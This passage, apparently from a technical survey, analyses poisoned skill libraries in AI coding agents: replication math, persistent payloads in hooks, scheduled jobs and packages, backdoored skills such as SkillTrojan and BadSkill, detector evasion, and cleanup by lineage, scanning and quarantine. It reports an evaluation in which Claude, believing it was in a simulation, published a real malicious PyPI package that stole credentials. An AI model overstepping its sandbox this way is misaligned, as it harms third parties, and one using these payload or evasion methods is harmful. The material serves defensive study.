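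When an infected skill produces more than one copy on average, growth is likely but not certain, because any one skill may produce no copies. If the number of copies in the first invented library follows a Poisson distribution, the line from a single infected skill dies out about 42% of the time. With eight separate lines, the chance that all die out is below 0.1%. An operator who cleaned that library but missed one infected skill would have a 58% chance of seeing the infection return.

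### Testing the formula

Wu and colleagues estimated $c$, $q$ and $\phi$ for each model in the withdrawal experiment and compared the result with the average growth per round in the self-poisoning rate. They took $c$ from the first round, so it differs somewhat from the single-round results. A value above one in the last two columns means growth.

| Model | Copying rate $c$ | Retrievals per round $q$ | Survival $\phi$ | Predicted $\rho$ | Observed growth per round |
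|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.442 | 18.25 | 0.910 | 7.33 | 1.145 |
| Gemma | 0.317 | 18.50 | 0.758 | 4.44 | 1.035 |
| Devstral | 0.517 | 16.68 | 0.760 | 6.55 | 0.983 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.200 | 6.54 | 0.993 | 1.30 | 0.871 |
| MiniMax | 0.308 | 5.86 | 0.984 | 1.78 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek | 0.450 | 12.30 | 0.995 | 5.51 | 0.457 |

The direction of the formula's predictions is a fairer test than their size, because a self-poisoning rate can't exceed 100%. Qwen3's rate started at about 35%, so it could have grown by at most 24% per round over five rounds. The formula does badly on direction. It predicts growth for all six models, but the rate rose only for Qwen3 and Gemma, although Devstral's came close to holding steady. DeepSeek had the third-highest predicted growth and the steepest decline.

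Most of the error probably comes from $q$. Wu and colleagues measured $q$ by adding each infected skill to the original library by itself and counting the tasks for which the retriever picked that skill. The retriever picked each of DeepSeek's infected skills for 12.3 tasks on average. In the real run, dozens of new skills entered the library together, and the retriever picked none of the infected ones.

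In epidemiology, the basic reproduction number assumes that everyone is susceptible, as Delamater and colleagues explain, while the effective reproduction number describes the population as it is. The formula's $q$ is closer to the basic number, but an operator needs the effective one. *Share-Borne AI Virus* avoided this problem by tracing who infected whom. Each assistant infected early on passed the attack to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, and the number fell below one as clean assistants ran out.

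Wu and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's collapse to crowding. Its skills each suit a narrow set of tasks, so they compete for the same few places in the prompt. Competition among infected skills alone can't explain the collapse, because whichever skill was chosen would still carry the payload, so clean skills must have taken those places. Wu and colleagues suspect the clean skills that DeepSeek wrote in the same rounds, but they leave testing this to future work.

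*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, notes that crowding repeatedly makes retrieval worse once a skill library reaches a moderate size. Still, zero retrievals in 765 attempts is surprising, because the tasks repeated every round and DeepSeek had written each infected skill for one of them. The retriever's rankings for those tasks would show which skills placed above the infected ones. Until someone checks them, it would be risky to assume that DeepSeek's infections die out on their own in other libraries.

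### Library turnover

Turnover is the share of the library that the system replaces in each round. A new infected skill can spread only if it gets a place in the library. In the formula, higher turnover raises $\phi$, at least until every new skill gets in.

Wu and colleagues varied how much of DeepSeek's library they replaced each round. When they replaced a quarter, the self-poisoning rate did not grow beyond its single-round level. At half, it levelled off at about 53%, and at three quarters it reached 60.1% and was still rising in the fifth round. They interpret this as a threshold between an infection that fades and one that sustains itself.

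However, the planted skills must have stayed in the library during these runs, because DeepSeek's figure reached 53% at the same turnover when they stayed and collapsed when Wu and colleagues withdrew them. The results show that turnover can amplify an attack while its source is still present, but not that DeepSeek's copies could survive without that source.

Turnover also removes infected skills, which the formula leaves out. If the system discards a random share $r$ of the library, an infected skill has a chance of $1-r$ of staying for another round. Adding the skills that stay to the new copies gives

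$$\mathbb{E}[Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t]=(1-r+c\,q\,\phi)\,Z_t$$

The infection now grows whenever $cq\phi$ is greater than $r$. With half the library replaced per round, the threshold falls from one to 0.5, and the infection in the second invented library, at 0.6, would grow by 10% per round instead of dying out. As long as there are enough new skills to fill the gaps, doubling $r$ also doubles $\phi$, so both sides of the inequality double. Turnover should therefore have more effect on how fast an infection grows or shrinks than on whether it grows.

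DeepSeek's results may have a simpler cause. Fast turnover discards the original harmless skills, leaving fewer to compete with the planted skills for places in the prompt. In a single-round test, cutting the harmless skills from 232 to 64 raised DeepSeek's self-poisoning rate from 41.8% to 60.1%, before any copies had entered the library.

Real systems rarely discard skills at random. The one in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) deletes a skill that the agent has not selected for five iterations in a row and merges new skills into similar existing ones. The deletion rule would soon remove infected skills like DeepSeek's but keep Qwen3's, which are widely used. The system can also promote a skill to a standing rule, which appears in every later prompt for the model that writes the code. If it promoted an infected skill, the payload would reach that model without having to be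 retrieved, and routine deletions would not remove it.

TrackRL, the system in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), evaluates skills by whether they improve the agent's results. It removed one skill after its measured benefit fell to −0.11 and the upper end of the confidence interval dropped below zero. It also protects new skills from removal while it gathers evidence about them. Neither paper's maintenance rules are designed to stop attackers, and an infected skill that does its ordinary job well could pass TrackRL's test indefinitely.

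## Payloads in generated code, configuration files and installed packages

Removing every infected skill from a library may not be enough, because a skill can write files, change settings and install software elsewhere on the computer. These changes remain after the operator deletes the skill. The steps needed to stop a payload left in this way depend mostly on whether a model has to read it again or the computer can run it without a model.

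### Text that a model obeys and code that runs without one

When a payload is stored as text, the attacker regains control only if the text reaches a model again and the model acts on it. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), a study of attacks on security-testing agents, calls this "soft persistence" and treats it as a weaker, conditional kind of persistence. In its example, an attacker adds a malicious skill to an agent called RedAmon, whose platform loads every active skill at the start of each later session.

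Code can run without a model agreeing to follow it. If the hypothetical printer company gave its agent a new model that refused to upload diagnostic files, the infected skill would stop causing uploads, but the nightly script would keep uploading them.

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in its review of 98 sources. It counts two attacks in the same skill separately when one relies on the model following an instruction and the other relies on executable code or package installation.

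Code is also more reliable for the attacker than written instructions. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of malicious skills and ran each one with a real coding agent in a sandbox, rewriting failures up to three times. Of the skills with payloads in code, 94.5% passed the test for malicious behaviour, compared with 88.2% of those that used written instructions to ask the agent for the same nine kinds of behaviour. The real gap is probably wider, because the test also passed a skill if the agent noticed the malicious instruction and refused it.

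### Where a payload can go

| Location | What starts the payload | Does it need the agent to run again? | Effect of replacing the model or erasing text memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script in a code repository | A person, a build system or an agent | No | None |
| Start-up instruction file | The harness loads it, and the model must obey | Yes | A new model may ignore it; erasing memory helps only if that includes this file |
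| Automatic hook | The harness, at a set event | It needs the harness, but not the model's cooperation | None, if the harness keeps its settings |
| Job in the operating system's scheduler | The operating system | No | None |
| Installed dependency | Its installer, or a program that uses it | No | None |
| Published package | Other people's computers, when they install or use it | No | None |

A script in a repository, the shared store for a project's code, can run long after the agent that wrote it has finished its work. Repositories also keep old versions. Guo and colleagues searched the histories of repositories that hosted malicious skills and recovered skills that registries had removed. An old version does nothing by itself, but restoring it brings back the payload.

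Start-up instruction files are text, so they take effect only when a model reads them. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares them to the programs that an operating system starts automatically. An infected skill that edits one of these files can change how the agent behaves even in sessions where nobody uses the skill.

Evans (2026), in *What's the 'Matter' with Skills?*, tested a similar route for the security company HiddenLayer, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. A malicious skill wrote a rule into the project's memory without triggering a permission request. The agent then added a malicious script to every web page the user asked for. The rule stayed in place even if the user deleted the skill. Deleting the rule would protect new pages, but pages the agent had already written would still contain the script, and visitors' browsers would run it with no model involved.

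A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point, such as before or after every tool use. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* notes that a hook can send data to an outside server each time it runs. The model doesn't have to read or approve the hook, so the hook would still run if a new model replaced the old one in the same harness.

Scheduled jobs can also work without the harness. Guo and colleagues' persistence category covers three common ways to restart a program on Linux: cron, which runs jobs at set times; the .bashrc file, which runs when a user opens a terminal; and systemd, which manages background services. Some agents have their own schedulers, which are less durable. Evans found that Claude Code could schedule tasks without asking permission, but these ran only until the session closed.

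A dependency is a package of software that another program needs. Installing one can automatically run a script with the user's permissions, and deleting the skill that requested the package doesn't uninstall it. A package can also infect a skill library. Evans found that a compromised Python package could add a malicious skill to the projects that used it and change their legitimate skills to call the new one. If an operator cleaned the library but kept the package, the infection could return.

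Some skills fetch instructions or code from a web address each time they run, so the payload can change after someone has reviewed the skill. Updates create the same problem. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) points out that a user's approval applies to the skill rather than to a particular version of it, so a malicious update inherits the approval the user gave to a harmless version.

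### An audit of 98,380 marketplace skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. They searched the scripts for signs of an attack, such as code that gathers passwords or downloads and runs other programs, and used GPT-5.2 to look for manipulative instructions. They identified 4,287 skills as possibly malicious.

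They then ran every candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic and file use. They saw suspicious behavior in 762 cases, such as a fake key leaving the container. Two of the researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the full collection. Most of the others were legitimate tools with security functions, such as password managers. One actor produced 85 of the 157 by impersonating well-known brands, so the overall percentages largely reflect a single campaign.

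The audit did not count persistent payloads. None of its 14 search patterns covered persistence, and the test was poorly suited to finding it because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and the containers kept nothing afterwards. A skill that edited a start-up file and did its damage a week later could easily have passed.

To estimate what they had missed, Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. They judged 1.9% to be attacks that needed more than one session. If that share holds for all 4,130, the audit missed roughly 80 such attacks, about half as many as it confirmed. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers, meaning conditions the tests had not met. If all of those were malicious, the total would be around 4,000, but code that stays inactive for a minute isn't necessarily an attack.

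The individual cases include several kinds of persistence. A skill called Hooks Automation used hooks to monitor every action, send the results to outside servers, and copy out the agent's memory at the end of each session. Two other skills stayed inactive until a codeword arrived through the hook system. Lark Agent came with a configuration file that connected the user's agent to the attacker's workspace. A skill for PowerPoint files tried every 30 seconds to open a connection that would let the attacker control the computer. It would presumably have kept trying while its process ran, whatever the agent was doing, but a restart would have stopped it unless something relaunched it.

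Plan Refine redirected every request for a Claude model to the attacker's server, which substituted a different model. Switching to another Claude model wouldn't have helped, because the requests would still have gone to that server.

The registries removed 147 of the 157 skills within 30 days of Liu and colleagues' report. This protected new users, but Li and colleagues note that copies remain in other repositories and on the computers of people who have already installed a skill.

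### Other malicious skills found in 2026

Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing platforms. Of these, 86.3% contained instructions for the agent to install a program that the skill supposedly needed. Once the agent had installed the program, the attacker no longer needed the skill. This percentage doesn't show how common the method is across the marketplace, because Guo and colleagues started from public reports of malicious skills, then looked for more by the same authors. Two accounts had published 81% of the collection.

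*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examined 82 skills that hid a payload behind a harmless cover story. Most stole passwords or installed malware, but the collection also included prompt injection that planted more hidden skills. Deleting only the skill the user chose to install would leave the planted ones in place.

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on the ClawHub registry and found that attackers republished the same skill under a different name or author. A blocklist of names would miss these republished skills, just as one missed the copies that coding agents wrote in the EvoMal experiments.

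### SkillTrojan: a payload in pieces

A reviewer can find a malicious script by reading it if the whole payload is in one place. *SkillTrojan* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that splits an encrypted payload among several tools in the installed skills. If the user's request contains a trigger phrase, the tools release their pieces while doing their normal work. Another tool then reassembles and runs the payload, and the agent still answers the user's question.

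The pieces disappear at the end of each run, so the attack persists only through the installed skills. Replacing the agent's model or erasing its memory does not remove them. The attack works only if the model calls all the necessary tools in a single run, so success varied widely between models. On questions about a hospital-records database, the payload ran in 97.2% of triggered cases with GPT-5.2 but only 26.7% with Qwen3-VL, the highest and lowest rates among nine models. On SWE-bench Verified, the rates for three models ranged from 63.9% to 92.8%.

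Feng and colleagues suggest that stronger models are easier to attack because they complete the sequence of tool calls more reliably. If so, upgrading the model could make the attack work better. But the pattern is loose, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary hospital questions with the infected skills installed, at 90.7%, and the payload ran in only 64.2% of its triggered cases.

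The infected skills also seemed to improve ordinary work. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the hospital questions rose from 73.0% to 89.3%, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the skills being useful in themselves. Testing whether the backdoor reduces accuracy would require a comparison with clean copies of the same skills, not with an agent that lacks them. Still, an operator who saw this improvement would have little reason to suspect the skills.

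Searching the tools' output for suspicious text did not reliably detect the attack. A simple detector flagged 78% of the intermediate outputs in one version of the attack and 21% in another that succeeded just as often. Triggered runs involved slightly more tool calls than clean ones, but the number stayed within the normal range for complex questions.

### BadSkill: a trigger in a bundled model

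Some skills include their own small model, for instance to classify requests. In *BADSKILL*, Tie, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained such models to switch the skill to a hidden behaviour when a particular combination of ordinary-looking settings appeared. Replacing the agent's main model would leave this small model in place, because it is part of the skill.

Tie and colleagues tested eight models, with 494 million to 7.1 billion parameters, on eight skills with triggers and five without. The hidden behaviour, writing a marker file, was harmless. It occurred in an average of 97.5% to 99.5% of triggered requests, depending on the model. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by at most 4.2 percentage points in the five triggered skills for which the paper gives separate results. Random typos weakened the attack but didn't stop it. With 10% typos, one model's average success rate fell from 98.9%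 to 80.7%.

Tie and colleagues also found that the attack reached 91.7% when only 3% of the training examples were poisoned. The low proportion matters less here than it would if the attacker had to insert examples into someone else's dataset, because this attacker trains the model and can use as many poisoned examples as they like.

Reading the skill's code can't reveal the trigger, which is in the small model's weights, but it might reveal the payload. In Tie and colleagues' design, the model only controls when the hidden behaviour runs, and the behaviour itself is in a separate branch of the skill. A reviewer could ask why a tool for summarising text also writes unexplained files. Tie and colleagues tested no defences and ran everything in a simulated skill environment, so it is unknown whether such reviews would work in practice.

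### The package that Claude published

Agent-written code can also end up on computers the agent has never accessed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes how this happened during a test of Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic had given Claude a security exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. No outside attacker had infected the agent. The prompt said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Claude found the fictional company's setup instructions, which told new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the real public registry for Python software. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real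 internet, but it convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner. The package sent the company's credentials to a collection point that Claude had set up, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems.

Claude was still working when automated scanners began installing the package, so part of that hour fell within its session. However, the 15 systems ran the code without any model, and ending the session would not have withdrawn the package. PyPI's security systems removed it, but removing a package from a registry doesn't uninstall copies people have already downloaded or invalidate passwords it has stolen.

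## Cleaning skill libraries and generated code

An operator who finds one infected skill has to assume there are others, along with files the agent wrote while using them. Searching for the payload works only if the operator knows what it looks like. The operator can instead start from the inputs known to be bad and trace forward to everything the system made from them.

### Following the lineage

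The procedure has five steps:

1. Stop new writes. Pause skill creation, scheduled jobs and log exports, so that the infection can't spread during the cleanup.
2. Mark the known bad inputs, such as a web page, a log or an installed skill.
3. Follow the lineage from each bad input to everything made from it, then to everything made from those items, until no new ones turn up.
4. Disable all of these items. Keep copies as evidence where no agent can read or run them.
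5. Rebuild the useful items from sources that step 3 did not reach.

Lineage forms a directed graph, with an arrow from each input to each item made from it. If $B$ is the set of known bad inputs, the affected set is

$$A = B \cup \{v : \text{a path leads from some } b \in B \text{ to } v\}$$

$A$ is easy to compute once the arrows exist, but recording them is hard because the system has to do it every time it writes something.

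Infected items are disabled before they are rebuilt so that the agent can't use them during the repair. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) follows this order for summaries, learned skills and tool procedures. It withdraws every affected item, rebuilds from what remains, and puts an item back only after checking it and everything it depends on. In the paper's tests, exposure to invalidated memory was 69.8% to 94.3% in systems that did not follow lineage, and 0% with this method. The 0% result requires a complete lineage record.

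Suppose the printer company's operator sees on Friday morning that the uploads have continued, and starts the cleanup again before the fine-tuning run. Meanwhile, another customer has reported the same error code. Monday's log is gone, but the skill's lineage entry still lists it.

| Item | Made from | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Web page with repair advice | Outside the system | Blocks it |
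| Monday's log | The web page | Marks its identifier as bad |
| Skill for the error code | Monday's log | Disables it and rebuilds it from the manufacturer's manual |
| Nightly script and its schedule entry | The skill, which was in the prompt when the agent wrote the script | Stops and removes both |
| Exported copy of Monday's log | Monday's log | Removes it from the training dataset |
| The new customer's log | The skill | Marks it as bad, so that no new skill comes from it |

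None of this recalls the files already sent out, so the affected customers also need new network passwords. *MemTX* (2026), a system for repairing agent memory, reverses tool actions where it can and logs the rest, such as sending out these files, as leaked, irreversible effects.

Rebuilding can also cause new harm if it reruns old tasks. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored to an earlier state may send a payment twice or reuse a revoked permission. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey reviewed had any rollback mechanism.

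### Missing links

The table assumes that the harness recorded which skill was in the prompt when the agent wrote the script. Many systems would not record this. Without that link, step 3 never reaches the script, so the company removes the skill but the script keeps uploading files every night. *MemTX* lists this as an inherent limit of its approach, since the system never repairs a derivation that nobody recorded.

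The operator has two ways to deal with such gaps. Searching all files for the attacker's address would find the script, but not an overgeneral rule like those in the SkillPoison and OEP experiments, because such rules contain nothing distinctive to search for. Disabling everything the agent has written since Monday would disable the script, but also a week of good work.

Because of these gaps, a lineage search cannot show that the operator removed every infected item. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that any claim of recovery list which derived items the operator repaired and tested, and which remain out of reach.

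### Skills with both clean and poisoned sources

A skill often has several sources. If the evolver had written the printer skill from both Monday's log and the manufacturer's manual, the operator would have to decide whether one clean source is enough to keep the skill.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes the lenient approach to an agent's notes and reasoning steps. Its method traces everything that depends on a faulty memory, then keeps any step that also has at least one trusted source, without checking whether that source supports the whole step. In the paper's example, a travel plan that sets a destination and a budget is kept even if its only trusted source concerns the destination. The same rule would keep the printer skill, including its upload step, because the manual supports the rest of the skill.

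Their results don't show that this rule is safe for skills. The method examined 143 derived memories, found trusted support for 141, and quarantined none, so the test mostly measured how well the method deletes known bad memories and redoes the work that relied on them. The method produced a correct new answer in 85.3% of 150 cases, compared with 40.7% for resetting the whole memory. In 26.6% of the cases it fixed, the failure came back when the same request ran again on the repaired memory. Redoing nearly every step cut that figure to 7.1%, but took 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7.

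When an attacker may be involved, the stricter rule is safer: the operator disables any skill with a poisoned source and rebuilds it from the clean sources alone. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, this would have removed few good memories. Turning off the check for clean support reduced the share of good memories kept from 100% to 98.6% and slightly improved recovery. The losses could be much larger in a library like that of *Agent Workflow Memory*, where routines build on earlier routines and hundreds of them may derive from one bad log.

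### Binding authority to an item's origin

Some systems infer lineage instead of recording it, for instance by asking a model where a note came from, and an attacker can exploit this. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways untrusted content can come to look trusted. The agent may rewrite it in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat it, or the attacker may plant several copies that seem to confirm each other.

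Louck's alternative is for the system to label each item, when storing it, by the channel it came through. Anything made from the item inherits the label of its least trusted source, however harmless the new text looks. The system checks the label before the agent takes a consequential action, such as sending data. If the key detail of the action came from an untrusted source, the action needs confirmation from two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that exact action. In the printer example, the upload address came from a web page, so it would remain untrusted in the log and in the skill, and the system would block the upload.

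Across eight models, these laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time with no defence and 47% against a defence based on inferred lineage. They never succeeded against Louck's method in 192 trials of each kind. The method allowed every legitimate action that had enough confirmation, but the user had to approve legitimate actions that didn't.

These guarantees depend on correct labels and cover only consequential actions. Louck does not claim to stop untrusted notes from biasing an agent's answers, so the wrong answers that SkillPoison causes would presumably get through. A script that the operating system starts by itself would also bypass a check on the agent's actions. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) proposes an earlier check, when a log is about to become a skill, and argues that the system should treat this step as an authorization decision based on where the log came from.

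### What detectors find

An operator without lineage records has to inspect the skills themselves. Wu and colleagues tested their name blocklist and three other detectors on the planted skills and the infected copies that agents wrote. One of the three is Bandit, an open-source scanner for risky patterns in Python code. The other two are small models from Meta, one trained to recognise unsafe content and the other prompt injection. A false positive is a clean skill that the detector flags.

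| Detector | Planted skills caught | False positives in the original library | Agent-written infected skills caught | False positives among agent-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name blocklist | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bandit | 100% | 8% | 85% | 19% |
| Bandit, after a one-line change to the payload | 25% | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Safety classifier | 25% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Injection classifier | 100% | 47% | 11% | 43% |

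Bandit performed best on the original payload, but almost all its detections came from one rule about how a program sends data. Changing the line that sends the data made that rule useless. The two classifiers did worse than chance on agent-written skills, flagging clean ones more often than infected ones. Deleting every skill the injection classifier flagged would therefore raise the proportion of infected skills in the library.

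Wu and colleagues also tried a filter that rejected infected skills just before the agent saved them. It kept every infected skill out of the library, but the payload had already run on 49 of 153 tasks because the agent ran its new tool before saving it. The filter also flagged 17% of harmless skills with similar monitoring code.

### Why screening submissions can come too late

Most existing defences inspect what the attacker submitted. Wu and colleagues prove that such a defence can't reduce copying once the agent has read a planted skill. Let $E_x$ be the event that a planted skill is in the prompt for task $x$, and that the defence has left the model, its instructions, the retriever, the tools and the rule for saving skills unchanged. Let $C_x$ be 1 if the agent then stores an infected copy. For any defence $D$ that looks only at submitted skills and at calls to skills by name,

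$$\Pr[C_x^{D}=1 \mid E_x] = \Pr[C_x^{\varnothing}=1 \mid E_x]$$

where $\varnothing$ means no defence. The proof is short. Once the planted skill is in the prompt, everything that determines what the agent writes is the same with the defence as without it, so the agent is just as likely to write an infected skill.

Screening can still help by keeping planted skills out of the prompt. If it halved the share of tasks on which DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a planted skill in its prompt, and the remaining tasks were typical, the self-poisoning rate would halve from 41.8% to 20.9%. The agent would still copy just as often when a planted skill was in its prompt.

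The theorem also does not cover a defence that reads the agent's own skills. Bandit and the classifiers performed poorly on those skills, but a different detector could do better.

### What one scan leaves behind

In a hypothetical library of 160 agent-written skills, 60 are infected and 100 are clean. The operator runs Bandit once and deletes everything it flags. At the rates in the table, this removes 51 infected skills and 19 clean ones. Of the 90 skills left, 9 are infected, or one in ten.

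Whether those nine matter depends on how fast they spread. The calculation makes four assumptions:

- Bandit's detection and false-positive rates from the EvoMal tests apply to this library, and the payload has not changed.
- Each surviving infected skill produces a Poisson-distributed number of copies per round with a mean of 1.5, the same invented reproduction number as in the earlier example of a growing infection.
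- The nine lines of copies grow independently and don't compete for places in the prompt.
- The operator does not scan again.

The chance $\eta$ that the line from one infected skill eventually dies out is the smallest solution of

$$\eta = e^{1.5(\eta-1)}$$

which is about 0.417. All nine lines die out with probability $0.417^9 \approx 0.0004$, or about one in 2,500. The scan removed 85% of the infection and had almost no effect on whether it would return.

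In practice, the number of surviving skills would vary. If Bandit catches each infected skill independently with 85% probability, the chance that the infection dies out rises to about 0.4%. For a 95% chance, the scanner would have to catch about 99.85% of the infected skills, because even one surviving skill is more likely than not to restart the infection.

Scanning every new skill before it enters the library would help much more than a single scan. If Bandit caught 85% of the copies in each round, the average number that got through would fall from 1.5 to 0.225, and the infection would die out. At the 7% detection rate for the changed payload, it would fall only to about 1.4. Even the 85% case is optimistic, because copies of a skill that Bandit missed are probably similar enough for it to miss them too. The operator would also lose 19% of clean new skills every round.

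### Lineage, scanning and rebuilding compared

| Method | What the operator needs to know | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion by lineage | At least one bad input, and what the system made from it | Record-keeping for every write, and rebuilding the disabled items | An unrecorded link leaves an infected item in place, and a false link removes a clean one |
| Scanning | What an infected skill looks like | Little to run, but it loses the clean skills it flags | It misses payloads in an unfamiliar form, and the survivors can spread |
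| Rebuilding the whole library | A clean starting point, such as a backup from before the infection | Everything the agent has learned since then | The backup is already infected, the agent meets the same bad source again, or the rebuilding tool is infected |

A backup is also useless if the infected agent can change it. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that damaged an agent's files and destroyed its backups. Only backups stored where the agent could not reach them survived, and these restored the original files exactly in all eight attacks. Each restoration also removed the one legitimate update the researchers had made since the backup. In real use, the loss would depend on how much the agent had learned since the backup.

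A fair measure of cleanup has to penalise both missed infections and lost work. *memorywire* (2026) does this with a benchmark called PurgeBench, which plants 30 poisoned entries in an agent's memory and scores the recovery as

$$\text{RC} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{ER} \cdot \text{UR}}{\text{ER}+\text{UR}} \times \text{RR}$$

ER is the share of poison removed, UR is the share of useful content kept, and RR measures whether the poison stays away. Doing nothing scores zero because it removes no poison, and wiping the store scores zero because it keeps no useful content. A set of content detectors scored only 0.036, while recovery based on recorded origins worked best. The same team designed the benchmark and the memory format that records those origins, so an independent test would be useful. Still, the result fits the EvoMal figures. An operator with good lineage records should start by using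 them for recovery, and one without them is probably safer restoring an old backup than relying on a scan.

### A warning in the agent's instructions

All three methods take time, and the agent may keep learning while the operator works. Wu and colleagues propose adding a short warning to the system prompt, which makes the agent less likely to write infected skills in the meantime. The warning says that code in retrieved skills may look like required infrastructure but actually be a sign of compromise, and it tells the agent to write only the code its task needs.

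In the single-round test, the warning cut every model's self-poisoning rate from at least 20% to at most 1.3%, and no payload contacted the attacker's server. The warning also worked when the payload was a different kind of malware and when the attacker tailored the planted skills to one type of task. The worst result in these variations was 6.7%, or one task out of 15.

The warning worked best when it told the agent what to leave out, but its exact wording mattered little. A shortened version and a paraphrase both kept DeepSeek's rate below 1%. Two vaguer warnings, which only told the agent to be careful, allowed rates of 30.1% and 31.4%. Wu and colleagues also rewrote the attack in several ways to evade the warning, and no version exceeded 1.3%. They have not tested an attacker who obtains the warning's exact text and optimises against it. All the rewritten attacks also used some form of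 banner, although DeepSeek had sometimes copied the payload without one.

The warning also reduced how often agents borrowed from harmless skills, from 13.7% to 2.0% for DeepSeek and from 11.8% to 6.5% for Devstral. Wu and colleagues found no significant drop in task completion, but they counted a task as complete if the agent submitted a solution within 15 steps, whether or not it was correct. Agents that borrow less from good code could therefore write worse solutions without lowering the completion rate.

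A model can ignore the warning. The warning also doesn't remove infected skills already in the library, so an agent that can call retrieved skills, as well as read them, could still run one.

### Keeping new skills in quarantine

Wu and colleagues' other proposal is a two-level skill library whose protection does not depend on how the model behaves. The retriever can pick only skills that a trusted curator has digitally signed and entered in a log. Every skill the agent writes goes into a separate quarantine, where no later task can retrieve it.

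With a secure signature scheme, the chance that a later task retrieves an infected skill written by the agent is provably negligible. If the planted skills are also removed, self-poisoning through the library stops, whichever model the agent uses and however the attacker writes the payload. The signature gate lowers the reproduction number because the agent retrieves practically no infected copies to imitate.

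The proof depends on conditions that an operator would need to enforce. The agent must have no access to the signing key and no way to persuade the curator to sign its work. Quarantined skills must also not reach the model by another route, such as an error message or a memory summary that quotes their code. The proof does not cover a planted skill that the curator signs by mistake. That skill can keep infecting new ones, although the copies stay in quarantine. The proof also does not rule out an agent writing a new infected skill and running it during the same task.

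The drawback is that the agent stops learning from its own skills, which is the reason for having the library. A curator could review quarantined skills and release the good ones, but then the guarantee depends on how often the curator makes mistakes. With the invented reproduction number of 1.5, a curator who independently caught more than a third of infected skills would bring that number below one. A curator relying on the detectors in the table might not catch that many if the payload were changed.

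### Review and monitoring in SkillJack

Ying and colleagues tried two checks that allow learning to continue. A language model reviewed each skill at extraction and blocked any it classified as malicious, and a runtime monitor blocked any action that matched one of 16 risky patterns. They tested both on 15 attack tasks with SkillX.

The review alone blocked 9.2% of the poisoned skills, and the attack triggered in one of the 15 tasks. It triggered in none with the monitor alone and in two with both. Ying and colleagues suggest that the review changed which skills the router picked, and that the replacements led to actions the monitor didn't recognise. This may be right, but two tasks are too few to tell. Zero triggers in 15 tasks is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%.

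The result probably overstates how well the review works. The review blocked fewer than one poisoned skill in ten, so it is surprising that it appeared to stop nearly all the attacks, when more than half had triggered without it in the larger test. A likely explanation is that the proxy for a triggered task relies partly on a model's verdict, so a malicious skill that gets past the review is also less likely to count as triggering.

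The monitor did badly when the wording changed. With Anything2Skill, which describes the same actions in blander language, the trigger rate on 20 clean tasks was 85.0% under the original 16 patterns. Ying and colleagues then added 38 patterns based on the failures they observed, and the rate fell to 20.0%, or 5.0% when the review was also used. A new payload could still get past the patterns by using different wording.

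Neither check is guaranteed to work, and Ying and colleagues did not fully measure the drawbacks of either. The monitor removes no skills, so the agent keeps all of them, including the infected ones. The monitor may also block legitimate backups and payments, and the study did not measure how often.

### When the rebuilding tool is infected

Rebuilding from clean sources relies on the build tool being clean too. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, showed what can happen when it isn't in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, which translates the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs.

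Thompson described a compiler that added a hidden password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. When it compiled its own source code, it added both behaviours to the new compiler. The attacker could then delete the malicious code from the source. Anyone who rebuilt the compiler from that clean source would have to use the infected compiler, and would get another infected compiler.

An agent that rewrites its own skills has a similar problem. If Friday's fine-tuning run trained the printer company's model to add an upload step, and that model also rewrites the skills, the rebuilt skill could contain the upload even though it appears in none of the remaining logs. An infected start-up file could have the same effect without any change to the weights.

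David A. Wheeler proposed a test for infected compilers in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independently made compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler was honestly built from that source, the final machine code should exactly match the suspect compiler's, provided that compilation always gives the same output for the same input. The second compiler can have faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same attack. The test does not check the source code, so someone still has to read it for payloads.

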